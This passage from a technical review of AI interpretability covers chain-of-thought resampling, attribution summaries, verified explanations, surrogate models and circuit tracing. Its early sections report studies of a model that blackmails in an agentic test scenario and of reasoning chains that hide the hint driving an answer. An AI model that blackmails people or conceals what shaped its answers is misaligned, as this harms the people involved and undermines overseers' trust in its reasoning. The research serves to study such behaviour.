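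They tried both kinds of edit on blackmail and on a related whistleblowing scenario. The new sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences, suggested alternatives, called for a pause or questioned the plan. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from another chain, by the same model or a different one. These edits mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing, while some on-policy edits eliminated the behaviour. Edits at randomly chosen positions showed a similar pattern.

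The immediate effects of the edits differed less. In the blackmail scenario, the model immediately changed its plan after 67% of on-policy edits and 62% to 65% of the others. The order was partly reversed in mathematics problems, where 32% of on-policy edits had no immediate effect, compared with 9% of handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. On-policy sentences may work better in the blackmail scenario both because the model was likely to write them and because they fit the details of the argument.

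Models also recover from much cruder disruptions. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interfered with the reasoning of nine models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all of them could normally solve. Their seven interventions included inserting false facts, random characters, paragraphs from Wikipedia and the start of an unrelated chain of reasoning. They made each change at five points in the chain and had the model finish it eight times. The models usually still reached the right answer, especially if they were larger or the change came late.

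Recovery often took a lot of extra reasoning. Inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia made the rest of the chain more than three times as long on average. Models typically responded to a disruption with a remark such as "Wait", and adding that word by hand improved recovery. The gain was usually small, but it reached about 20 percentage points when unrelated reasoning appeared early in the chain. If the answer stays the same after an edit, the edited step may still have mattered, because the model may have corrected the problem in its later reasoning.

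Paraphrasing the reasoning so far, while keeping its meaning, reduced accuracy more consistently than any other intervention. The paraphrase removed many expressions of doubt, and the models then continued in the same confident style. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from 15.3% in ordinary chains to 7.6%, and several models' chains became about 60% shorter. This is a problem for any measure that treats two sentences with the same meaning as interchangeable. However, von Recum and colleagues rewrote everything up to the chosen point, a much larger change than rewording one sentence.

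### Influences that the chain never mentions

The most serious objection to studying written reasoning is that the reasoning can leave out what determined the answer. If the prompt for a multiple-choice question includes a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", a model may choose B more often without mentioning the professor. Macar and colleagues used resampling to find where such a hint has its effect.

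They ran a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on questions from a standard test, with and without a hint towards a wrong answer, and sampled 100 responses to each version of each question. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each, they picked a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the chain's first sentence into a prompt that had no hint and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

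The more of the chain Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence. The word "Wait" was also 30% less common in chains written with a hint. The researchers conclude that the hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. In their view, the reasoning is biased but genuine, not a justification made up after the model has settled on an answer.

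The experiment shows that the text itself influences the answer, since the transplanted sentences have an effect even without the hint. It doesn't show how much of the rise is specific to hints. The researchers chose chains that ended in the hinted answer, and any chain that ends in a given answer probably contains reasoning that favours it. Comparing these chains with ones that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would separate the two effects.

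The last experiment looked for influences across many chains. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. The researchers used eight résumés on which its decisions varied and gave each résumé four names, stereotypically Black or White and female or male. They generated 500 chains for each combination and resampled once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences into clusters and calculated each cluster's average effect on the probability of an interview:

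$$\text{Effect}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{s_i\in C}\bigl[p(\text{yes}\mid s_1,\dots,s_i)-p(\text{yes}\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\bigr].$$

This approach spreads the computation over thousands of chains and also gives the direction of the effect. Sentences such as "But the question is whether to interview" had the most consistent effect, raising the probability for all eight résumés by between 1.2 and 7.5 percentage points. An interview is a smaller commitment than a job offer, so this reminder may lower the standard. "Therefore, the answer is no" had almost no effect, although a refusal followed it 99% of the time, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

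Other effects were less clear. Macar and colleagues write that calling a candidate overqualified was among the strongest influences against an interview. Their detailed results include several negative effects for remarks about seniority, but "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the probability of an interview for four of the eight résumés. This may be because the model had already noted the candidate's seniority, so the probability had fallen earlier. Most of these effects are only one or two percentage points, so they could also be noise.

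Macar and colleagues then compared Black women with White men, between whom earlier research had found the largest difference in decisions. Sentences that favoured an interview were somewhat more common in chains about Black women, but the correlation was only 0.25. A separate statistical analysis suggested that differences in which sentences appeared could account for an average of 77.5% of the effect of race and sex, though the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. A bias can therefore affect which sentences appear in the reasoning even when none of them mentions it, but detecting this requires many chains.

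An effect of this kind measures how far a sentence moves the model from what it was already likely to do. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines a step's importance similarly and points out that importance in this sense can differ from necessity. Suppose a strong model is evaluating a logical expression and gets the right answer every time, no matter which step one resamples from. No step then changes the expected result, but the model might still fail if it were prevented from working out one of the steps at all.

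### How the likely answer changes along the chain

Macar and colleagues consider the main limitation of resampling to be the computation it requires. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 100 sentences needs 10,000 continuations, which is too many for checking a model's reasoning while the model is in use.

*Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) describes a measure that takes less compute. It masks part of the reasoning and records how far the probability of the answer falls, so the model has to process the text again but doesn't write anything new. Training models to put more weight on the parts with the largest falls brought modest but consistent improvements, and reversing the weights made performance worse, so the measure contains useful information. But like other measures that use a fixed response, it can't show what the model would have written instead. The model also would not normally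 produce a chain of reasoning with a gap in it.

Resampling can also be used to track how the distribution of final answers changes along a chain. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, stopped a chain every 16 tokens, had the model finish it 16 times and recorded how often each final answer came up. In one example, 12 is the most likely answer at first, and then the probability shifts to 18. Earlier studies often tracked only the distribution's entropy, which measures how uncertain the answer is. Tracking entropy alone can miss such a shift completely, because entropy is the same whether 12 has a probability of 0.8 and 18 has 0.2 or the other way round.

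For each chain, they measure how many answers remain plausible, how often the leading answer changes, how far the probabilities move in total and when one answer takes a lasting lead. They also classify the path to the result. For example, in a "rescue" the right answer starts behind but leads by the end, while in an "escape" it leads at first but loses its lead with further reasoning.

They applied this to 16 models and four sets of mathematics and science questions. Models with similar accuracy often had quite different mixtures of these paths. In the most accurate combinations of model and question set, the model tended to consider fewer answers, change its leading answer less often and settle on one earlier. More capable models may have less need to change course, so making a model settle earlier wouldn't necessarily improve it.

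With only 16 continuations at each point, some of the movement must be chance. When two answers are equally likely, the more frequent one among the 16 will often change from point to point even if the model's probabilities stay the same. A trajectory shows when the likely answer changed, but not which words changed it. To find that out, one would have to replace the sentences around the shift and resample, as Macar and colleagues do.

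On every measure, chains from the same model on the same set of questions differed more from one another than the models' averages did. One chain is therefore a poor guide to how a model usually reaches its answers, even on questions of the same type.

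## Summarising behaviour across many inputs

An auditor who asks how a lending model generally treats low earners is asking about thousands of applicants. Before anyone can answer, she has to decide which applicants to include, how much weight to give each kind, and which aspect of the output to examine.

The first lending model shows why. Low income raises its score by 0.20 if the loan is small and by 0.40 if it is large. A large loan raises the score by 0.10 if income is adequate and by 0.30 if it is low. Suppose a bank uses the model at two branches with different customers, and averages each effect over the applicants at that branch:

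| | Share with low income | Share wanting a large loan | Average effect of low income | Average effect of a large loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 90% | 10% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Branch B | 10% | 90% | 0.38 | 0.12 |

The size of the loan matters more at branch A and income matters more at branch B, although both use the same model. The answer changes again if the auditor asks about refusals, because with a threshold of 0.25 the size of the loan has no effect on them at either branch.

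Even datasets that look alike can give different summaries of the same model. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature is set to different values for everyone in a dataset. In *Do Not Explain Without Context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) drew such a plot for a model of heart disease, then altered the data while keeping the distribution of each variable almost the same. The original plot rose steadily, but the new one did not. The researchers chose the alterations to produce this result, so plots from ordinary datasets may differ less. But a company could do the same to hide how its model behaves, so auditors have reason to check a plot on several datasets.

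The right population depends on the question, as does the right baseline for a single score. In another of their examples, a goalkeeper's rating for reflexes raises his predicted market value compared with all footballers but lowers it compared with the most valuable goalkeepers. Someone advising him on how to become more valuable needs the second comparison.

### Averaged attributions

The simplest summary averages each feature's attributions over many single scores. If a feature adds 0.3 for half the cases and subtracts 0.3 for the rest, its average is zero, even though it changes every score. Most software therefore averages the absolute values, which gives 0.3. But a feature that adds 0.3 in every case also gets 0.3, and so does one that adds 3 for a tenth of the cases and nothing for the others. The mean absolute value doesn't show which cases a feature affects, or in which direction.

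For *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten developers, all of whom had ranked features this way at some point in their work. The researchers compared the usual ranking with three others. The first uses the range between a feature's highest and lowest attributions, the second uses the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which ignores outliers, and the third counts how often a feature is among the three most important for a case.

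They tried all four on a model that uses American census data to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a lower mean absolute value, 0.43, but was among the top three for 34%.

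Seven of the developers then answered questions about a model, first with the usual ranking and then with all four. Five looked for features on which the rankings disagreed, to learn more about the model or to start debugging it. One found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant missing or mistyped data. The extra rankings also made the developers less certain that they understood the model. One was "a little confused" about which ranking to trust, and several worried about how long comparing them would take. Okeson and colleagues welcomed this uncertainty because they had hoped to reduce overconfidence. They did not measure whether the developers' conclusions became more accurate, and everyone saw the single ranking first.

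A mean absolute value of zero looks safer to interpret, since no attributions can have cancelled across cases. But effects can also cancel within each attribution. Suppose every applicant in the data has either both warning signs or neither, and a third invented lending model gives these scores:

| | Small loan | Large loan |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate income | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Low income | 0.20 | 0.20 |

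If SHAP fills in missing features from the whole population, it gives income an attribution of exactly zero for every applicant in the data, even though low income raises the score for a small loan and lowers it for a large one. This happens because SHAP averages over both effects, including combinations of feature values that no real applicant has.

In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) give a stronger example in which a feature matters among the real cases but still gets zero for all of them. They recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the attributions, so that every combination of values can occur. In the third lending model, income's mean absolute attribution then becomes 0.025. They prove that a feature can safely be discarded if its mean absolute attribution on the shuffled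 data is zero, and that it has only a small effect on the predictions if that attribution is small. The guarantee doesn't cover the sign of the effect or which cases it concerns.

### Rules about attributions

A more detailed summary states when a feature gets a high or low attribution. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) uses the example of a model that judges whether a film review is positive. In one review, the word "memorable" has a SHAP value of 0.48, and a reader might conclude that strongly positive words generally raise the prediction. ExSum turns this guess into a rule that pairs a condition for selecting words with a range that their attributions should fall into. Here the condition is that a word is more positive than "memorable", and the range is 0.48 to 1.

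Three numbers measure the quality of a rule. Let U be a random word in a random review, e(U) its attribution, and b(U) the range that the rule predicts, and let a(U) be 1 if the rule applies to the word. Then

$$\text{coverage}=P[a(U)=1],\qquad \text{validity}=P[e(U)\in b(U)\mid a(U)=1],$$

$$\text{sharpness}=1-\mathbb{E}\bigl[P_E(b(U))\mid a(U)=1\bigr],$$

where P_E(b) is the share of all attributions that fall in the range b. (The full definition of sharpness also corrects for values that occur very often.) Sharpness is necessary because a range from −1 to 1 would make any rule valid.

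The rule about "memorable" has 1.6% coverage, 99.8% sharpness and only 3.1% validity, so it is precise but almost always wrong. To raise its validity to 90%, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which lowered its sharpness to 28.6%. They also expected words such as "the" and "of" to have attributions within 0.05 of zero, but this held only 64% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues then wrote nine rules that together cover every word. On reviews that they hadn't used to write the rules, validity was 89.4% and sharpness was 26.2%. An attribution picked at random would fall within the predicted range about 74% of the time, so the rules improve on chance by only about 15 percentage points. They call this a "crude understanding" of the attributions. Giving each word in 30 reviews its own range took more than 500 rules, covered less than 60% of the words and did no better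 overall.

Writing the nine rules took about three hours, but they showed that common words such as "the" tend to have positive attributions, which would have been easy to miss from a few examples. This happens because SHAP masks words to measure their effect, and the model scores the resulting ungrammatical sentences more negatively. As this example shows, the main weakness of the approach is that even when ExSum describes the attributions accurately, its summary includes any misleading features of the attribution method.

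### Guarantees for a region of inputs

Logic-based explanations describe the model's decisions directly and allow no exceptions. Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, give the example of a network that approves credit for a 30-year-old employed applicant with a good loan history. If "employed" and "good loan history" form an abductive explanation, the network approves everyone who shares these two features, whatever their age and income. Formally, for an input x in a region R, it is a smallest set of features X, in the sense that none can be left out, such that

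$$\text{for all }x'\in R:\quad x'_i=x_i\ \text{for every } i\in X\ \Rightarrow\ f(x')=f(x).$$

To find one, a program starts with all the features fixed and tries to free them one at a time. At each step, a solver checks whether any values of the freed features could change the decision. If the solver proves that none could, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the program fixes it again.

The program has to test the freed features together. For example, suppose an applicant has neither warning sign in the first lending model, and the lender refuses at 0.50. Freeing income alone can't cause a refusal, because the score can reach only 0.30, and freeing the loan alone can't either. Freeing both can, because the score can then reach 0.60. The program can therefore reach two correct explanations, depending on the order. If it frees income first, the explanation is the small loan, and if it frees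 the loan first, the explanation is the adequate income.

These explanations don't need a distribution, but someone still has to choose the region. If the region includes people who couldn't exist, one of them can force an extra feature into the explanation. The guarantee also doesn't show how many real applicants it covers. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* relaxes the guarantee by looking for features that keep the decision stable with high probability over a distribution. It notes that a small sample can miss interactions that appear only in other parts of the input space.

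An abductive explanation fixes features at exact values, which can make it narrow. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) instead produce formulas that relate features to one another. For a network that predicts heart attack risk, a formula can describe a boundary that depends on age and cholesterol jointly. The method uses a solver to prove that the network can't put a given patient in another class, then derives from the proof a more general condition that still guarantees the same classification. For this network, a typical formula had 51 inequalities and took 0.04 seconds to compute. Reducing it to about four inequalities took 17 seconds, and on larger networks the full reduction timed out.

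The main obstacle is the size of the network. On one dataset with 14 features, Queiroz and colleagues' baseline took 32 seconds for a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons and 6,156 seconds for a network with four such layers. Dividing the input range into slices cut the time for the larger network to 3,867 seconds, but slowed the computation on some other datasets.

In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) work with far larger networks by accepting that the solver will sometimes fail. They sort pixels into those that provably can't change the decision, those for which the program found a change that alters it, and those that remain unknown. The older definition puts the last two groups together. On their largest network, the program took about seven hours per image and found no change that altered the decision.

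| | Largest network | Region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queiroz and colleagues | Four hidden layers of 16 neurons | The full range of every feature | 64 minutes for a set of test cases |
| Labbaf and colleagues | One hidden layer of 200 neurons | Any region that a formula can describe | About 10 seconds per image, without simplifying the formula |
| De Palma and colleagues | 230,000 activations, 17 million parameters | Images in which no pixel value changes by more than 6% of its range | 1.8 hours per image |

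For the largest network, the guarantee covers the smallest region, a set of near-copies of one photograph, so it is closer to a local explanation than to a summary of behaviour. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) compute bounds on the network's output to remove many pixels from an explanation at once. This let them produce the first explanations of their kind for a ResNet, a common type of image network, but loose bounds can leave unnecessary pixels in the explanation. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), current solvers still can't handle state-of-the-art networks.

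### Global surrogates

A global surrogate gives up the guarantee in exchange for a description of the whole model. It is a simpler model that someone trains on the original model's outputs instead of the true answers. *ReasonX* (2026) shows how little this takes: one records the labels that a neural network predicts and fits a decision tree with at most three levels to them. The usual measure of success is fidelity, how closely the surrogate g matches the model f on test inputs. For numerical outputs it is often

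$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_j\bigl(f(x_j)-g(x_j)\bigr)^2}{\sum_j\bigl(f(x_j)-\bar f\,\bigr)^2},$$

where f̄ is the model's average output. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

Language models can now write surrogates. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage. They planted an artificial relationship in most of the networks, such as a risk that rises once a meaningless laboratory value exceeds 6. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to explain each network and write a formula that reproduced its predictions. The formula could use straight lines, lines that start at a threshold, and products of two features.

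When GPT-6 Astra had the network's weights but no tools, it found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but became unreliable at 3,457. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and its formulas had an R² between 0.88 and 0.98. In 21 runs on networks with nothing planted, it never reported one of the planted relationships. It did equally well when the tool gave it only the network's predictions, so it didn't need the weights to explain these networks.

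In a follow-up, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), Liu and Yang trained eight models of four kinds on data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. They also made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a reversed risk factor or a group whose risk the model underestimated. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times and could see only predictions. Its formulas had an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a standard formula the researchers fitted. The typical gap in log-odds was 0.126, or about 13% in a patient's odds. For neural networks it was 0.269, or about 31%.

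GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. It also reported many other problems. The researchers could check 1,089 of these, and 60% failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, usually a slight jump in a model built from steps, but 164 matched nothing the researchers could find in the model. A script found all 24 planted flaws, though the people who wrote it knew which kinds to look for. The prompt given to GPT-6 Astra also named the three kinds of problem, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would find a flaw of an unexpected kind.

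A faithful formula also reproduces whatever noise the model has learned. Of 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra found in the models that had no planted flaws, only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. The formulas were long, with a median of 128 terms.

### What a good average match can hide

The main objection to surrogates is that a high average score can hide failures on the inputs that matter most. Suppose a surrogate matches a clinical model exactly for 99% of patients and is wrong by 1 in log-odds for the rest. Its mean squared error is 0.01, and if the model's log-odds have a variance of 1, its R² is 0.99. Yet its odds are off by a factor of 2.7 for every patient in the remaining 1%. In a specialist hospital where this group makes up 30% of patients, the mean squared error would be 0.30.

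*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a general version of this. If a simplified explanation is wrong in some rare region, putting more weight on that region makes the explanation's average error large, while the original model does as well as before. The paper concludes that no single simplification can stay faithful under every distribution. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found a similar problem in a surrogate for explaining one input. The surrogate matched the model markedly worse near the input than farther away, but it still scored well over the whole neighbourhood because most test points lay some way from the input.

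A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. If every low earner in the data wants a large loan and nobody else does, a surrogate that uses only income can perfectly match a model that uses only loan size. Their outputs will differ once a low earner asks for a small loan. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studies this problem in research that examines an open language model as a stand-in for a closed one. It found that two models could make similar predictions without having similar attributions.

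A surrogate can closely match a model and still miss the part of its behaviour that people most want to understand. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) found linear surrogates that closely matched a neural network but lost its accuracy advantage over simple models. Some predicted the true answers less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

The best response to these failures is to measure and report them. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends stating the share of test cases in which the fit is acceptable and marking the regions where the surrogate is unreliable. This is easier than testing a model's accuracy, because the surrogate only has to match the model, and anyone who can query the model can produce more test cases without waiting for patient outcomes. An auditor concerned about a rare group can generate thousands of such patients and measure the error for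 them alone. To check for wrong reasons, she can enter made-up applicants with low incomes who want small loans, even if the data contain none.

This answers the objection for any group someone thinks to test. Random testing helps with the others, since a random sample of 300 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one from a group that makes up 1% of the population. But one patient is easy to overlook in an average, and there are too many possible groups to test them all. Choosing which groups to test requires some idea of how the model works, and examining its internal parts may provide one.

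## Explaining behaviour by internal mechanism

Two models can give the same answers on every input tested and still reach them in different ways. Suppose two language models both complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One has memorised a capital for each large city, while the other works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas. If a prompt describes a newly founded town in Texas, only the second model can name the capital. An auditor who could see how each model reached its answer would know to test small and new towns before either model had failed on one.

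Mechanistic interpretability looks for such steps inside neural networks, and its usual unit of explanation is the circuit. A network can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are its parts, such as neurons or attention heads, and whose edges are the connections between them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a piece of this graph that contains at least one path from the inputs to the outputs. A circuit explains a behaviour only if it can reproduce that behaviour without the rest of the network and someone has worked out what each part of the circuit computes.

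### Finding and testing a circuit

Researchers usually find circuits by replacing activations, the numbers that a network's parts produce as it processes an input. They run the model on two prompts that call for different answers, copy a part's activation from one run into the other, and record how much the answer changes. Parts that change it a lot are candidates for the circuit. They then look for earlier parts that affect these candidates, working back towards the input.

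Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, traced how models answer questions about a document to particular attention heads. In some documents they changed the answer, for example by moving Seattle's Space Needle to New York, so a model that answered "New York" must have taken the answer from the document. In others they replaced the answer with a punctuation mark, so the model had to rely on memory. Replacing the activations of about ten attention heads cut the average probability of an answer from the document to below 5%. Answers from memory depended on more than 30 heads, and the two groups overlapped little.

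*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect-object identification. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. One group suppresses the repeated name, John, and another copies the remaining name to the output.

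Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average performance on the task when only certain parts work normally and the others have their activations replaced by averages from other prompts. The tests are:

- Faithfulness: F(C) is close to F(M), so the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model.
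- Completeness: for every set K of parts in the circuit, F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K), so removing the same parts from both has the same effect.
- Minimality: for every part v in the circuit, there is some set K of other parts such that removing v as well as K clearly changes the circuit's performance.

An example adapted from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why one test is not enough. Suppose a small medical network has two internal neurons, A and B, that both switch on when a patient has a fever. The network issues a warning if either is on.

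| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Yes | No | Yes |
| B only | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neuron A reproduces every warning by itself, so a circuit containing only A passes the faithfulness test. But if A is switched off, the circuit stops issuing warnings, while the whole network continues because of B. The completeness test detects this difference. Replacing only one activation at a time would miss the importance of both neurons, because switching off either one alone doesn't change the network's warnings.

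GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over when the heads that normally copy the name stop working. All three tests supported their circuit but also showed gaps in it.

The task has since become a standard benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured GPT-2 small's accuracy on it at 79.7%, so a full account would also have to explain why the model fails on about one prompt in five. Researchers now use language models to search for circuits, and because this circuit is well known, a system that seems to rediscover it may just be recalling published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit from the published literature, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

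### Circuits that explain a single number

A circuit describes internal steps, but the behaviour it explains is often summarised as a single number. Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one and averaging the difference over many prompts. Two systems can have the same average and behave differently. Suppose the model's difference is +4 on 80 of 100 prompts and −1 on the other 20, where it picks the wrong name, so the average is +3. A circuit with a difference of +3 on every prompt would seem perfectly faithful by this measure, yet it would never make the model's mistakes, which a prompt-by-prompt comparison would reveal.

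Basu and colleagues also averaged a single number, the probability of the answer. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, explain why it is hard to use more than one. They used Integrated Gradients to measure how much each internal part of an image classifier contributed to its output on 50,000 photographs. The classifier has 1,000 classes, so measuring contributions to each class separately would have made the data a thousand times larger. They call a single target "crucial", and mostly used the score of the network's top-ranked class.

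Such a target can still lead to useful findings. Melander and colleagues grouped parts of a network that tended to contribute together, then removed the 2% most closely tied to the class "black widow". The network became much worse at recognising that spider but recognised everything else about as well as before.

### Attribution graphs

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a circuit made of neurons can be hard to read. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for the model's layers of neurons. Its units, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas. These internal features are different from the input features of earlier sections. The substitute for Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million internal features, of which about 235 are active at each token.

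The replacement model, which is the original model with this substitute in place, is a rough copy. In tests on a smaller language model, the best version had the same most likely next token as the original for 50% of prompts. The tests excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher.

To explain the model's behaviour on one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy for that prompt alone. They run the original model, record the difference between each layer's output and the copy's, and add these differences to the copy as fixed error terms. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then produces exactly the same output as the original.

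These fixed values also make the connections between internal features simple to calculate. The contribution of internal feature s to a later one, t, is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where a_s is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection between them. The contributions to t add up to its total input. This resembles the sum property of feature attributions, but applies at every step inside the model. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active internal features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens.

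Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the nodes that have little influence on the output. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the trade-off was as follows:

| Nodes kept | Share of important inputs accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

They then group internal features with similar meanings by hand. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt about Dallas. In the graph, internal features for Dallas activate those for Texas, which combine with those for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. The model therefore seems to use both methods described at the start of this section.

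Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it by intervening in the original model. They suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the original model uses the intermediate step.

More systematic checks were less favourable. Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs' estimates of how much one internal feature influences another with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they altered activations in both the original model and the corrected copy, the effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew over the following layers. The corrected copy has the same output as the original on the chosen prompt, but it may not respond to changes in the same way.

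Some graphs explain very little. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capital letters, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal. Fixed attention patterns cause a different problem. If "Aunt" appears again after "Aunt Sally", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not why the model attended to it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns as well.

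Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even in those examples the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They also judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. A tidy graph could satisfy its readers and still be wrong, so the interventions matter more than the success rate.

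### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph explains how a model came to favour certain tokens after one prompt. Learning how the model handles capitals in general would require combining many graphs, which may have few nodes in common. Ameisen and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Haiku has many internal features that lead it to say a particular word, which suggested that each stands for something more specific. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no internal feature was active for all twelve. Each covered only some of the contexts in which the model says "during", and larger substitutes divided the contexts more finely. Grouping internal features by hand solves this problem for one graph, but the group may have different members on the next prompt.

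An alternative is to ignore prompts and study the connection strengths between internal features, since some of these are the same for every input. But millions of features have to pass information through a channel with far fewer dimensions, so unrelated ones can end up strongly connected by accident. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. A connection can look important even though the two features are never active together.

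Removing every connection between features that are never active together would also remove some important ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and other features suppress them when the question mentions a well-known person. If the suppression always works, the two sets of features are never active together, yet the connection between them helps explain why the model answers. The fixed connection strengths also leave out effects that pass through attention, which change with the prompt.

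Ameisen and colleagues had more success with addition. They gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the internal features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. Addition is unusually easy to study because the researchers could list every case and knew the right answers. Even so, they mislabelled several features at first, when they looked only at examples of text.

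By 2026, researchers had automated parts of this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group internal features by their descriptions. For 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, the model produced a group for the intermediate step. They also annotated 1,000 graphs for text from Wikipedia and used a language model to pick out those worth a person's time. *ADAG* (2026) also automates writing the descriptions, and applies its method to questions about capitals and to harmful medical advice. These systems make graphs much less work to read, but each graph still explains only a single prompt.

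*Circuit-Diff* (2026) does combine graphs, for different phrasings of the same fact. It gives each internal feature i a score Φᵢ(p) for each phrasing p and discards those that push in opposite directions on different phrasings. It then averages the scores over all m phrasings:

$$\mathrm{MPD}_i=\Bigl(\frac1m\sum_p \Phi_i(p)^{\rho}\Bigr)^{1/\rho}.$$

The exponent ρ determines which features count as important. Suppose one internal feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. With ρ = ½, their averages are 1 and 0.25, so the feature that recurs ranks higher. With ρ = 2, their averages are 1 and 2, so the feature with a strong effect on a single phrasing ranks higher. Combining graphs therefore involves the same kind of choice as averaging attributions. The combined graph covers one fact in several wordings, which is far from a general account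 of how the model recalls facts.

Researchers at the company Goodfire question whether a substitute is needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that neurons only seemed tangled because of flaws in early networks and in the tools for studying them. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one well-known image network were interpretable, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in language models can also be described concisely and that their activity is predictable. If this holds up, researchers could explain a model without the error terms that a substitute introduces, though Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. Researchers who understood each neuron would still have to explain how millions of them produce a behaviour together.

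### Explanations as statistical estimates

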